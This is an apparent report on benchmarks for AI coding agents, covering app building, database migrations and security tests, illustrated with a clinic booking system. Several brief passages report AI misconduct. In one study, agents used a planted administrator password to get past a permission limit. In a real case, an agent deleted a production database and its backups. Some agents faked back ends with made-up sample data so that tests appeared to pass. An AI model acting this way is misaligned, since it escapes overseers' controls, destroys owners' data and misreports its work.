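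An attempt counts only if the whole result is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the first try 46% of the time (48 of 105) and GPT-5.2 42% (44 of 105), a difference well within chance. No open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, exceeded 12%.

Agents did better at adding features to a stable reference version than at starting afresh, although Vaezipoor regards adding a feature as inherently harder because the agent must first understand the existing code. This was probably because the reference version already had a working database, login and page layout, which left the agent fewer basic parts to get wrong. When agents had to extend applications they had built themselves, seven of the nine models did worse, and complete failures became much more common. The clinic's owner would be in this situation if an agent had built the first version. A test that ends with the first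 version would not show how its hidden faults affect later work.

Scores on ViBench rose quickly. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 87.8% and GPT-5.5 86.5% on building applications from scratch, a test that by then included 24 applications. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 46%, which also covered changes to existing code. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 24 applications, so the scores may include partial credit or repeated attempts.

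Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to check its own product, according to Vaezipoor. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) advertises a session in which Replit's president presented the benchmark as a way to predict how models perform in production. *Partial Routing* (2026) reports that Replit also checks its agent with online A/B tests, in which some users get the changed agent and others the old one.

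*Partial Routing* also used ViBench to test a harness in which a lead model could delegate parts of the work to other models. In one run over the 15 applications, the lead model scored 74.3 when it worked alone and between 73.3 and 88.1 when it delegated, depending on the instructions for delegating. In the highest-scoring arrangement, the lead model opened a browser in only one of its 15 builds, which complicates the finding about self-testing. This was a single run, and the other models may have done the testing, but the number of browser actions does not reliably predict success in every harness.

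### Products that grow over many requests

By November 2026, models were scoring close to the maximum on many coding benchmarks, and Replit had a harder test. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 products modelled on widely used software. Catasta is Replit's president, and the company uses the results to choose the models on its platform, so it has a reason to want accurate scores, at least for the sort of customer it serves.

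The agent receives a series of feature requests for each product, about 14 on average and 241 in all. The grader tests each product only after it is finished, using an average of 32 test plans per product and 544 in all. A build passes only if it passes every test plan for its product.

Another benchmark, *EvoWeb* (2026), shows why a long series of requests is harder than separate tasks. In the sixth of ten requests, the owner of a page for collecting links wants to pin favourites to the top and have unpinned links return to their old places in the list. If the application stores only the current order, the agent has to notice that the old places are missing, change how the application stores the order, and preserve the links the owner has already entered. Decisions made for the first request can therefore make the sixth easy or difficult.

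Catasta tested nine models. The three strongest passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model delivered a fully working product. Across three releases of one model family, the share of working products on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. That comparison covers the eight products that Replit has since published. Replit is keeping the other nine private, which will matter more as developers begin to train models on the public ones.

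### From passed plans to working products

Each product has to pass about 32 plans. If every plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, a product would have about a 52% chance of passing them all (0.98^32). Most of the gap between 98% and 65% therefore comes from requiring each product to pass every plan.

The observed 65% of builds with no failures is higher than the 52% expected if failures were independent, which suggests that failures cluster. At a 98% pass rate per plan, a build fails 0.64 plans on average. If failures were independent, 48% of builds would have at least one, and those builds would average about 1.3 failed plans. If only 35% of builds have any failures, the average among them is about 1.8. Such clustering is expected in software, because one fault can break several plans. If the clinic's login is broken for receptionists, every plan that involves a receptionist fails,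 while another build without that fault can pass everything. Failures would also cluster because some products are easier than others.

The published figures are maxima over models, so the 98% and the 65% may belong to different models. The inference about clustering still holds for the model that reached 65%, because its pass rate on plans can't have been above the maximum. Rounding matters more, since a true rate of 98.4% would give 60% under independence, not far below 65%. The number of builds is also a problem. If each model built each product once, 65% means 11 products out of 17, while independence predicts about nine, and a difference of two could easily be luck.

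Vibe Code Bench provides stronger evidence. Its five best models in March passed 56% of workflows on average. If workflows failed independently, about 3% of applications would have passed every workflow and fewer than 1% would have failed every one, even if each application had only six workflows, the minimum. The actual shares were 8.8% and 12.8%. Tran and colleagues found that better models did better mainly because fewer of their applications scored zero, not because all of them improved a little.

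By the same arithmetic, if the 32 plans are independent, a model that finishes 3% of its products passes about 90% of the plans, and one that finishes 53% passes about 98%. The fifty-point rise in finished products therefore corresponds to a rise of about eight points in plans passed. Both measures are useful, since the clinic's owner cares whether the whole application works, while a developer who will repair the remaining faults cares how many there are. Cutting the failure rate from one plan in ten to one in fifty is a large gain for both of them. But a headline about a jump from 3% to 53% could easily suggest that the models had acquired an entirely new ability.

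### Working without a written description

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gave agents no written requirements, unlike all the benchmarks above. The agents had to explore 54 existing applications, about half of them websites and the rest Android apps, using only the screen, a pointer and a keyboard, and then rebuild them. A grader checked the copies against 1,446 requirements that the agents never saw. The best of five leading systems fully reproduced 22.9% of them.

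The result isn't directly comparable with the scores above, because the applications, the grader and the unit of scoring all differ. Xu and Yu attribute the failures to both incomplete exploration and faulty building. An agent that never opened the cancellation page, for example, would have no reason to build one. Engineers who replace an old system often have to explore it to work out what it does, and an agent's score on Vibe Code Bench or ViBench gives little information about how well it would do this.

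## Experiments on databases and schema changes

An agent that builds a new application starts with empty tables, so a bad schema can't damage existing data. The clinic's database holds years of bookings, and people use it all day. A schema migration has to preserve the existing rows and their meaning. Old and new code must both work during the release, because servers often restart one at a time and a receptionist's browser may still have yesterday's page open. The migration also can't lock a busy table for long, and the team needs a way to recover if it goes wrong.

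### A required column in the clinic's database

Suppose the appointments table has a text column, changed_by, in which the current code saves a name such as "Dr Lee". The owner's record of changes needs a reliable link to a user account, so an agent adds a required column for the account's number:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ADD COLUMN changed_by_id bigint NOT NULL;
```

NOT NULL requires a value in every row. PostgreSQL accepts this statement on an empty test table but rejects it on the clinic's table, because the old appointments would have no value in the new column. The rejection is harmless because it leaves the table unchanged, but a quick repair could do damage. Adding "DEFAULT 1" makes the statement succeed but attributes every past change to user number 1. A test that only checked whether the migration ran would miss this error.

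A safer version works in four stages:

```sql
-- Add: the old code can ignore this column
ALTER TABLE appointments ADD COLUMN changed_by_id bigint;

-- Fill: match names to accounts, one batch at a time
UPDATE appointments a SET changed_by_id = u.id
FROM users u
WHERE u.name = a.changed_by AND a.changed_by_id IS NULL
  AND a.id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000;

-- Enforce: require a value in new rows, then check the old ones
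ALTER TABLE appointments ADD CONSTRAINT changed_by_id_set
  CHECK (changed_by_id IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;
ALTER TABLE appointments VALIDATE CONSTRAINT changed_by_id_set;

-- Remove: only when nothing uses the old column
ALTER TABLE appointments DROP COLUMN changed_by;
```

After the first stage, the team releases code that writes both columns. The team must stop every server still running the old code before the third stage, or bookings on those servers will fail.

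The second stage needs judgement as well as SQL. A doctor who left may have no account, and "Reception" may match no user. Those rows stay empty, so the final check in the third stage fails and somebody notices. But if two users have the same name, PostgreSQL uses one of them without a warning.

The last stage is the hardest to undo. Mashraki points out in *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database* that no later SQL statement can restore everything a dropped column contained. The code change alone also can't show whether another program still reads the column, because that depends on live traffic and on the versions people are running.

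Locks hardly matter for a clinic with 50,000 appointments, where the checks take a fraction of a second, but they do matter on large tables. Mashraki describes a migration that requires every user's email address to be unique. It passes its tests on a table with 40 rows, but in production PostgreSQL blocks the whole table for 90 seconds while it builds an index, and nobody can log in. The scenario is an illustration, and Mashraki works on Atlas, a product for managing migrations, but PostgreSQL does lock tables in this way. Mashraki also asserts that agents know the safe patterns and write the blocking version anyway, but gives no measurements.

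### Checking that data reaches the database

*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduced FullStack-Bench, which checks an application's database as well as its screen and API. Agents build applications from 101 written descriptions. A browser agent then runs 647 tests on the screen, and another AI agent runs 604 tests on the API by finding its endpoints and sending requests. The grader collects the database's log during both kinds of test and counts an action as successful only if the log shows suitable database activity.

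Another 389 tests check the database's structure. The grader extracts the column names and the first five rows of every table, and a language model decides whether they meet the requirement.

The table gives results from February 2026 for four harnesses, all running Qwen3-Coder-480B. In the screen and API columns, the first figure is computed without the database log and the second with it.

| Harness | Screen | API | Database structure |
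|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8% → 64.7% | 83.4% → 77.8% | 77.9% |
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4% → 56.0% | 67.2% → 39.6% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% → 40.4% | 64.9% → 35.8% | 72.5% |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8% → 20.3% | 35.9% → 12.7% | 13.6% |

Almost half of the API tests that OpenHands seemed to pass did not produce the right database activity. Lu and colleagues attribute such results to agents using made-up sample data instead of a working back end. OpenHands scored much higher on database structure than on the stricter API measure, which suggests that it often created suitable tables but didn't connect the server to them properly. A benchmark that checks only the server's replies could therefore overstate an agent's skill considerably.

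The screen scores fell by only a few points, perhaps because many screen tests involve no stored data.

Lu and colleagues also built FullStack-Dev, the winning harness. It gives the agent a tool that starts the server, sends a request and returns the reply, much as the grader does. Without this tool, the stricter API score fell from 77.8% to 57.9%, while the database score fell by 1.3 points. With the same model, the stricter API score ranged from 12.7% to 77.8% across the four harnesses in the table. The ICML 2026 version of *FullStack-Agent* reports the same gains as the February version and adds no results for newer models.

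Column names and five rows also don't show whether a column is required, whether row-level security is on, or whether an index exists to keep searches fast. More importantly for migrations, the agent creates every table itself, so no existing data is at risk. The benchmark tests whether the agent can store new data.

### Small tasks with near-perfect scores

Supabase (2026) released its own benchmark, Supabase Evals, on July 31. The company sells the back end that Vibe Code Bench requires agents to use. Its tasks cover four stages of a project:

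- Build, for example by creating a database schema.
- Deploy the application.
- Investigate why something is broken.
- Resolve the problem, for example by repairing a faulty access rule.

Supabase based the tasks on support tickets, bug reports and similar records, then selected the smallest set that covered each product area and topic. Agents work with a containerised copy of the real Supabase system. Programs check facts such as whether a user can read certain data, and a language model judges what the programs can't check.

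On August 4, 2026, Supabase's leaderboard showed GPT-5.6 Sol passing every task without extra guidance. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each scored 95%, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 79%. These percentages are consistent with a suite of 19 tasks, nine of them Build tasks, so 95% would mean one failure. Supabase also lets an agent retry once after a failure. If attempts were independent, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass 96% of the time.

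Supabase ran the agents with and without "skills", which are written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. In the launch results, Sonnet 5 scored 78% on Build without skills and 100% with them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 mini each gained 11 points, reaching 100% and 89%. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 already scored 100% without skills. If there are nine Build tasks, Sonnet 5 gained two tasks and the two GPT models gained one each. Four days later, the leaderboard listed Sonnet 5 at 100% on Build without skills. That unexplained change is as large as the benefit reported for skills, so the benefit could be due to chance.

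The guidance can help only if the agent loads it. Agents at first loaded Supabase's PostgreSQL guidance in about 10% of sessions. After Supabase rewrote the guidance's description, they loaded it in 60%.

Supabase observed that agents tended to write migrations by hand, even in projects that use a declarative schema, a file that describes the database's intended structure and from which a tool works out the necessary changes. Supabase treats this as a fault, and so would Mashraki, whose product computes migrations from such files. But a tool that compares two structures can't determine which account belongs to "Dr Lee", and Mashraki accepts that people or agents still have to write the fill stage.

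Supabase has a commercial interest in showing that agents work well with its product. It also changes its guidance when agents fail, then uses the same benchmark to confirm the improvement. This is sensible product testing, but it makes high scores weaker evidence about databases in general. *Introducing Fullstack-Bench* describes an older test, on a separate benchmark with a similar name, in which Jayakar had an agent add a back end to a file-sharing application. The agent completed 33 of 34 checks on Convex, a competing platform sold by Jayakar's company, but only 16 on Supabase. Each figure comes from a single run in which a person could give hints, and neither company's test is a neutral comparison.

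The Rails project has a less direct commercial interest in its evaluations, whose August scores appear above, because they compare models within one framework. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) sets 21 small tasks in Writebook, an application for publishing books online. The tasks include bug fixes, security repairs, speed improvements and small features. Each model gets three attempts per task with the same simple harness, and hidden tests check how the result behaves.

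The first eight models solved six of the 21 tasks in every run. Only 8 of 24 runs succeeded on a task to erase a user's account, which was inspired by European privacy law. Kryukov and Petrov attribute the difficulty to the lack of a clear stopping point. The clinic would face the same problem with a patient's account, because appointments, invoices and messages may all contain personal data, and the clinic may have to keep some of them.

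Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to treat each score as 21 observations with about five points of noise in either direction. That margin may be too small for predicting results on new tasks, because 21 independent observations give a standard error of about 6.5 points for a model that scores 90%. The gap between Opus 5 at 92% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 84% is therefore inconclusive. Settings can matter more than the choice between leading models. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 73% at its default reasoning effort to about 86% at a higher one.

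Like Supabase, Kryukov and Petrov found that agents often ignored a framework's built-in features. Each task had a suitable built-in Rails function, but the best August model used it unprompted in only 35% of runs. Custom code passes the same tests but leaves the owner with more to maintain.

By September 2, Claude Fable 5.1 had tied Opus 5 at 92%. Kryukov and Petrov wrote that the small tasks were becoming less able to distinguish the best models. By late November, the methodology on Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* page also included feature requests in a second application and longer projects in new and existing applications.

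The August evaluations used one application with a minimal setup. Kryukov and Petrov state that they did not test multiple databases or sharding (splitting one database's rows across several servers). They also left out the Solid stack, a group of Rails components that can keep background jobs, cached data and live messages in the database. None of the three suites includes results on how an agent's migration affects a large table while old and new versions of an application are both using it.

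### Populated tables and irreversible loss

As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to grade schema migrations on populated databases under load. Some benchmarks test related skills, such as designing a schema and writing the SQL that creates it (*Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios*, 2026). EvoWeb's request to pin favourite links comes closer because the agent must preserve links that the owner has already entered, but it involves no heavy traffic.

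*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) includes the task closest to the clinic's required column. The agent must add a required currency field to a shop's existing orders. It is told that all of those orders are in Turkish lira, so it can fill in the old rows without the clinic's problem with names. The database is small, and no customers use it during the change.

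Kaya and colleagues designed the study to measure damage, and one result shows why a correct final table is not enough evidence of good engineering. In some trials, the agent's database account lacked permission to change the schema. In 18 of 288 such trials on the currency task, the agent found an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in another table and used it to make the change. Checking only the finished table would have shown the requested change but not how the agent made it.

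The agents ran on small open-weight models, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. Another part of the study avoids that problem by using scripts instead of a model to make typical mistakes on four databases. Without a backup, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, and 18 of 21 on MySQL. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, neither database permanently lost any of the protected rows. But the researchers took the backup just before the mistake. A clinic that restored last night's copy, with no log of later changes, would lose today's bookings.

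The choice of database also affects recovery from a migration that fails halfway. PostgreSQL can group most schema changes into a transaction, a set of steps that it completes or cancels together. MySQL makes each schema change permanent immediately. In the scripted tests, cancelling a transaction restored a deleted table on PostgreSQL but not on MySQL. An agent that has learned to rely on PostgreSQL's behaviour could cause serious damage on a database like MySQL, and tests that use only Supabase, which runs on PostgreSQL, would not reveal this.

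Kaya and colleagues disclose that they develop LibreDB Studio, a database tool. They also describe a real case from February 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data, along with its automated backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the database a day later from a copy that the agent couldn't reach. After a deletion like this in a benchmark, the evaluation system creates a new database for the next attempt.

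### Simulating a production database

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that researchers can simulate production conditions. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) already does this in part. Each of its 454 test cases puts an agent in charge of a faulty PostgreSQL or MySQL database with a set of queries to run. The faults include transactions that block one another by holding locks. After the agent's repair, the grader reruns the queries and compares their performance with that of the healthy database.

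The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most scored below 45. Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected difficult cases, so the low scores don't show how agents would handle typical faults. The benchmark also tests whether agents can repair faults, while a migration test would need to check whether they avoid causing them.

For the clinic, such a test could work as follows.

1. The researchers fill the appointments table with, say, 50 million rows, including names that match no account or more than one. They save a copy to restore before each attempt.
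2. They run the old and new versions of the server together, while a program books and moves appointments through both.
3. They apply the agent's migration and record every failed request and the longest delay.
4. They compare the old rows with the saved copy, allowing only the changes that the task requires.
5. They practise a recovery and count the bookings that it loses.

The last two steps could largely use the methods of Kaya and colleagues, who compared the database's state before and after each attempt, tried to recover lost data, and confirmed in advance that their grader could detect deliberate damage. For the second step, Jayakar named Jepsen and Antithesis as possible future additions to Convex's benchmark. Both are tools for finding errors in systems that handle many operations at once. Another useful element would be a tempting but destructive recovery command, which a commenter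 proposed in the launch discussion Rossman opened for Supabase Evals. The grader would check the record of the agent's actions to see whether it ran the command.

Researchers could also have a program scan each migration for statements known to block a table, as Mashraki's product does. This takes much less computing than testing every attempt on 50 million rows. The scan would catch the unique-email migration, but it couldn't show whether the lock would last a tenth of a second or 90 seconds.

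Building realistic cases takes care as well as computing power. Zhao and colleagues used language models to generate faults, but some of the faults never occurred. One case assumed that locking certain rows would stop other users from reading the table, but every read succeeded. The researchers had to filter the cases and have experts revise them.

Old clients are harder to imitate because their owners may have forgotten them. The clinic's accountant might have a spreadsheet that has read the changed_by column every month for six years, with no trace of it in the application's code. A benchmark could include such a client, record its queries in the database's log, and test whether the agent checks far enough back in the log before dropping the column.

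## Experiments on logins, permissions and security

Functional tests check that an application works correctly for its legitimate users. Security depends just as much on rejecting requests that should fail, and tests written from a list of features rarely include such requests. An agent can therefore build an application that passes every functional test but exposes every patient's records.

### Checking the login and checking the owner

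Suppose the clinic's patients can open an appointment at an address such as /appointments/412. Here are two versions of the server code, slightly simplified:

```python
# Version A: any logged-in user may see the appointment
def show_appointment(request, appointment_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    return find_appointment(appointment_id)

# Version B: only the patient concerned, or staff
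def show_appointment(request, appointment_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    appointment = find_appointment(appointment_id)
    if appointment.patient_id != user.id and not user.is_staff:
        return forbidden()
    return appointment
```

Version A has authentication but no authorization. Both versions show patients their own appointments and block visitors who haven't logged in, so both pass the usual tests. They differ only when one patient requests another patient's appointment, which Version A shows and Version B doesn't. To test that, the grader needs two patient accounts, and the person who writes the test has to think of trying this. Version B still shows appointments to the bookkeeper, who should see only invoices, and a test with two patients would miss this.

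A browser-agent grader would probably miss version A's fault too, because every page looks normal and the calendar links only to the patient's own appointments, so clicking through the application never leads to anybody else's. This is consistent with the access failures that Tran and colleagues recorded on Vibe Code Bench, which all came from rules that were too strict. An agent that loosened a rule whenever something failed to load could raise its score on such a test while making the application less safe.

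### Working programs that fail under attack

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests each program for both correctness and security. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 server frameworks. The model receives a description of the endpoints and writes the whole server. The grader runs functional tests, then a set of exploits, which are programs that try to misuse the server in known ways. Exploits would also fail against a server that does nothing, so a solution counts as correct and secure only if it passes the functional tests and every exploit fails.

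The best model in February 2025, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. The true share of insecure programs may have been higher, since a program that withstood these exploits could still be vulnerable to others.

Those scores are now out of date. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reports three newer BaxBench runs, each covering the 28 scenarios in one Python framework. The table shows results for prompts that didn't mention security and for prompts with a reminder that named the weaknesses the exploits would target.

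| Run | No reminder: working programs | Of these, secure | Exact reminder: working programs | Of these, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call, FastAPI | 26 | 17 | 27 | 23 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 23 | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| Agent, Flask | 24 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

Without a reminder, 22 of the 73 working programs (30%) were insecure. That is lower than the 2025 average of about half, but FastAPI and Flask are popular frameworks, and the 2025 average also included less familiar ones. The exact reminder reduced the insecure share to 13%, but in the Flask run it broke so many programs that the number of correct and secure ones fell from 18 to 15. Each run had only 28 scenarios, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

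BaxBench scores may also depend partly on the task's format. *SecPI* (2026), a paper on training models to write secure code, suggests that the models it tested scored very low partly because BaxBench uses an unusual format, in which a model receives a formal description of the endpoints and must answer with a complete server. Trouble with the format would lower the share of working programs but would not show much about security.

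Other tests of recent models found a much larger gap. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Ilya Kabanov gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models 200 tasks from two security benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. More than half of each model's working answers were therefore insecure. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but says it had no part in designing the tests. The insecure share depends heavily on how researchers choose their tasks, so neither 30% nor "more than half" is a general rate for AI-written code.

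### Feature requests in existing projects

SusVibes, which appeared in December 2025, applies the same double test to changes in existing code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, describe its current version, with 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. They made each task from a real security repair:

1. They found a change in which a project's developers had repaired a known weakness and added tests for it.
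2. They went back to the version just before the repair and had an agent delete the feature that contained the weakness.
3. Another agent wrote a feature request that described what the deleted code should do, without mentioning the weakness.
4. The agent under test writes the feature. The grader runs the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the repair.

The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. This check is stronger than ABC-Bench's because it shows that the security tests detect a mistake somebody really made, not just missing code. It also means that the functional tests, about 67 per task, cannot detect the flaw in any of the 186 tasks.

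Zhao and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness solved the most tasks, at 57.0%, but its solutions were both correct and secure on only 11.8% of tasks, so 79% of its working solutions contained the weakness. Newer models didn't always write more secure code. Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent, but on the tasks that all four models solved, 21% of its solutions were secure, averaged over the harnesses, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

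One task involved the function in Django, a widely used web framework, that compares a password with the stored one. The project's repaired code takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version gave correct answers but returned early in some cases, and the difference in timing could reveal which usernames exist. The agent's code would pass an ordinary test, which checks the answers but not how long they take.

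Every task comes from a feature that human programmers first wrote insecurely, so their original code would score zero. The 11.8% result therefore does not show that agents are worse than human engineers. A fair comparison would need engineers to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

Endor Labs, which sells software security, runs commercial agents on SusVibes tasks. It asks the agents to follow security best practices, leaves out tasks whose security tests are unreasonably strict, and removes credit when an agent recalled or looked up the published fix. The table combines the 2025 result with scores published in September in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The last column is the middle column divided by the one before it.

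| Agent | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The 2025 result used slightly different tasks and rules, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it. More than half of the best agent's working solutions were still insecure. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 because it produces more working code, since about the same proportion of each model's working code is secure. Without the rule about recalled repairs, Opus 5 would have led Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3%.

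One task involved Home Assistant, a program for controlling smart homes, whose error log can contain sensitive information. The original developers served the log as a plain file, and the project's login check didn't cover plain files, so anybody on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves files, noticed the gap before writing anything, and put the log behind the login. According to Compagna, no other agent on the leaderboard solved this task securely. Both versions would have passed a functional test that opened the log as a logged-in user.

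### One paragraph of security requirements

Coding agents may write insecure code because nobody asks them for secure code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, November 2026) tested this on 400 new web applications. They were built from 100 specifications, ranging from tiny utilities to systems with several user roles. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every specification twice, once with each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the specification and a request for an application that runs. The other added a fixed paragraph of security requirements, including hashed passwords, secure cookies and access control that limits users to their own data.

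Andročec then ran the same automatic scanners on all 400 applications. Some scanners read each application's source code, others sent requests to the running application, and others checked its dependencies (the outside packages it uses) against lists of known weaknesses.

| Measure | Neutral prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
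| Serious findings in the agents' own code, all applications | 103 | 54 |
| Serious findings in dependencies, all applications | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The paragraph reduced findings by 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%) after adjustment for tool, language and application complexity. The effect was similar in both tools but may have been weaker for complex applications. The reduction was 26% in the most complex group and 37% in the simplest, though the confidence intervals overlap.

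Serious findings rose from 301 to 398 because the applications had more dependencies, while the number of serious findings per dependency didn't rise. Three packages accounted for all the serious findings that came only from newly added Node.js packages. Agents could have met the same requirements with other packages. Twelve applications used only such alternatives and had no serious dependency findings, although Andročec didn't assign the packages at random. Many of the additions were also unnecessary, and an experienced engineer would probably have questioned adding a login to a unit converter, for example. Among Node.js applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 95% included a login or session package when the prompt had the security paragraph, compared with 45% when it didn't.

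The scanners' findings aren't confirmed weaknesses, and about half came from a scan that only observes the application's normal replies. Most of the improvement was in protective settings, such as security headers and cookie options. These results don't show whether the agents wrote version A or version B of the clinic's code. The paragraph included an explicit request for ownership checks, but a general-purpose scanner has no information about which patient an appointment belongs to. Testing those checks would require tests written for each application, like BaxBench's exploits.

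### A login system at four levels of guidance

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, examined authentication more closely in July 2026. They asked five coding assistants for a small Python application with registration, login and a private page. The assistants were Google Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Cursor's free version, OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Sonnet 4.6. The prompts had four levels:

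- A plain request for a working application.
- The same request with the word "secure" added.
- That request with a list of requirements from the US government's guidelines on digital identity.
- A follow-up in which the assistant compared its earlier code with the list, then corrected it.

The researchers checked the code against a list of protections and attacked the running applications to confirm the gaps. The table shows, for each of four protections, how many of the five assistants included it.

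| Protection | Plain | "Secure" | Guidelines | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries that keep user input separate from commands | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Logout that ends the session | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Locking an account after repeated failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ending a session after a period of inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Every assistant wrote safe database queries without being asked. The word "secure" led only one assistant, Copilot with Sonnet 4.6, to add an account lock or an inactivity limit, while specific requirements led nearly all of them to do so. Even after the follow-up, Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 never added protection against forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser submit something. The guidelines in the prompt didn't mention that protection, so its absence is some evidence of what the assistants add unasked.

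Singh and colleagues conclude that the follow-up is "strictly required" for comprehensive security, but 20 combinations of assistant and prompt are too few to support so strong a claim. The follow-up also gave each assistant a second chance to work on the code, and the study did not have any assistant revise its code without the guidelines for comparison. The plain prompt may also have discouraged some protections, because it asked for the application to be simple as well as production-ready.

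The application has only one kind of user, and its private page shows a welcome message and a logout button. It holds no records that one user could steal from another. The study therefore provides evidence about authentication but almost none about authorization. An assistant that did well on it could still write version A for the clinic.

### Missing skill or missing instruction

An agent may omit a protection because it can't provide it, or because nobody asked for it. The login study mostly supports the second explanation, since the same assistants added account locks when the prompt listed them. Two of the three new BaxBench runs also support it, since exact reminders produced more secure programs. Vero and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that models could often write secure code but didn't pay attention to security.

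That explanation fits SusVibes less well, because its standard prompt already reminded agents to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4 the exact category of weakness to avoid, the number of correct and secure solutions rose only from 22 to 28 across 186 tasks, and the number of working solutions fell from 106 to 103. When they instead asked the agent to predict the likely weaknesses before it began, 27 solutions were correct and secure, but only 93 worked. The agent selected about seven categories per task and still often missed the right one. The newer agents that Endor Labs tested were also told to follow best practices, and more than half of their working solutions were insecure.

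The type of task may account for much of this difference. Adding an account lock to a new application is a standard job with many published examples. Protecting Home Assistant's log required the agent to find out how that project handled files and logins. Andročec similarly argues that an instruction can help most when an agent is choosing the settings of a new application, because an existing project has already fixed many of them. If so, a security paragraph would help an agent more with the clinic's first version than with the receptionist role years later.

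How often models write secure code also depends on the kind of weakness. Veracode, another security company, gave 18 models short programming tasks in October 2026 that did not mention security. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports an average pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol highest at 73%. The models prevented user input from acting as a database command in 84% of the relevant tasks, but from acting as code in a web page in only 18%. These two weaknesses have the same basic cause, so a general indifference to security would not produce such a large difference. More probably, agents write code in the usual way, and the usual way to write a database query is now the safe one.

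In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Vechev also reports that agents wrote insecure code more often when the surrounding code was insecure. For new server applications, insecure surrounding code reduced correct and secure solutions by 3.4% on average. For memory-safety tasks in C and C++, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. Asking agents to be careful about security weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers asked agents to explain their choices, the agents recognised the weakness they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. Those agents had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it while writing, although it is easier to recognise a flaw when asked about it than to notice it unprompted.

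Which explanation is correct affects how to read a benchmark score. If the agent lacks only the instruction, a test that never mentions security measures what it does by default and understates what it can do for a team that specifies its requirements well. If the agent lacks the skill, detailed requirements will not help much, and its score with exact hints is close to the limit of its ability. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the same tasks with and without hints, as BaxBench does, and by reporting working and secure solutions separately.

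But a missing instruction is not a complete excuse. The clinic's owner is unlikely to write that patients must not read one another's records, because it seems too obvious to mention. A competent engineer would add the ownership check anyway, so the score without a security prompt is the relevant measure of engineering skill. A security team that always supplies detailed requirements would find the score with a security prompt more useful.

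Ong and Vikati (2026) made this distinction when they tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. They wrote 25 checks for stated requirements, such as refusing an ordinary user access to an administrator's page, and eight for protections nobody had requested, such as slowing down repeated failed logins. Sorting checks this way takes some care. If the clinic's description says that "patients can see their own appointments", most engineers would conclude that patients can't see anyone else's, but a strict reader could put a check for that restriction in either group.

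## How reliable the graders and the scores are

A score depends on the grader, the tasks, the harness and how researchers sort their checks. Several teams have measured the size of these effects, including those of AI agents that grade applications through the browser.

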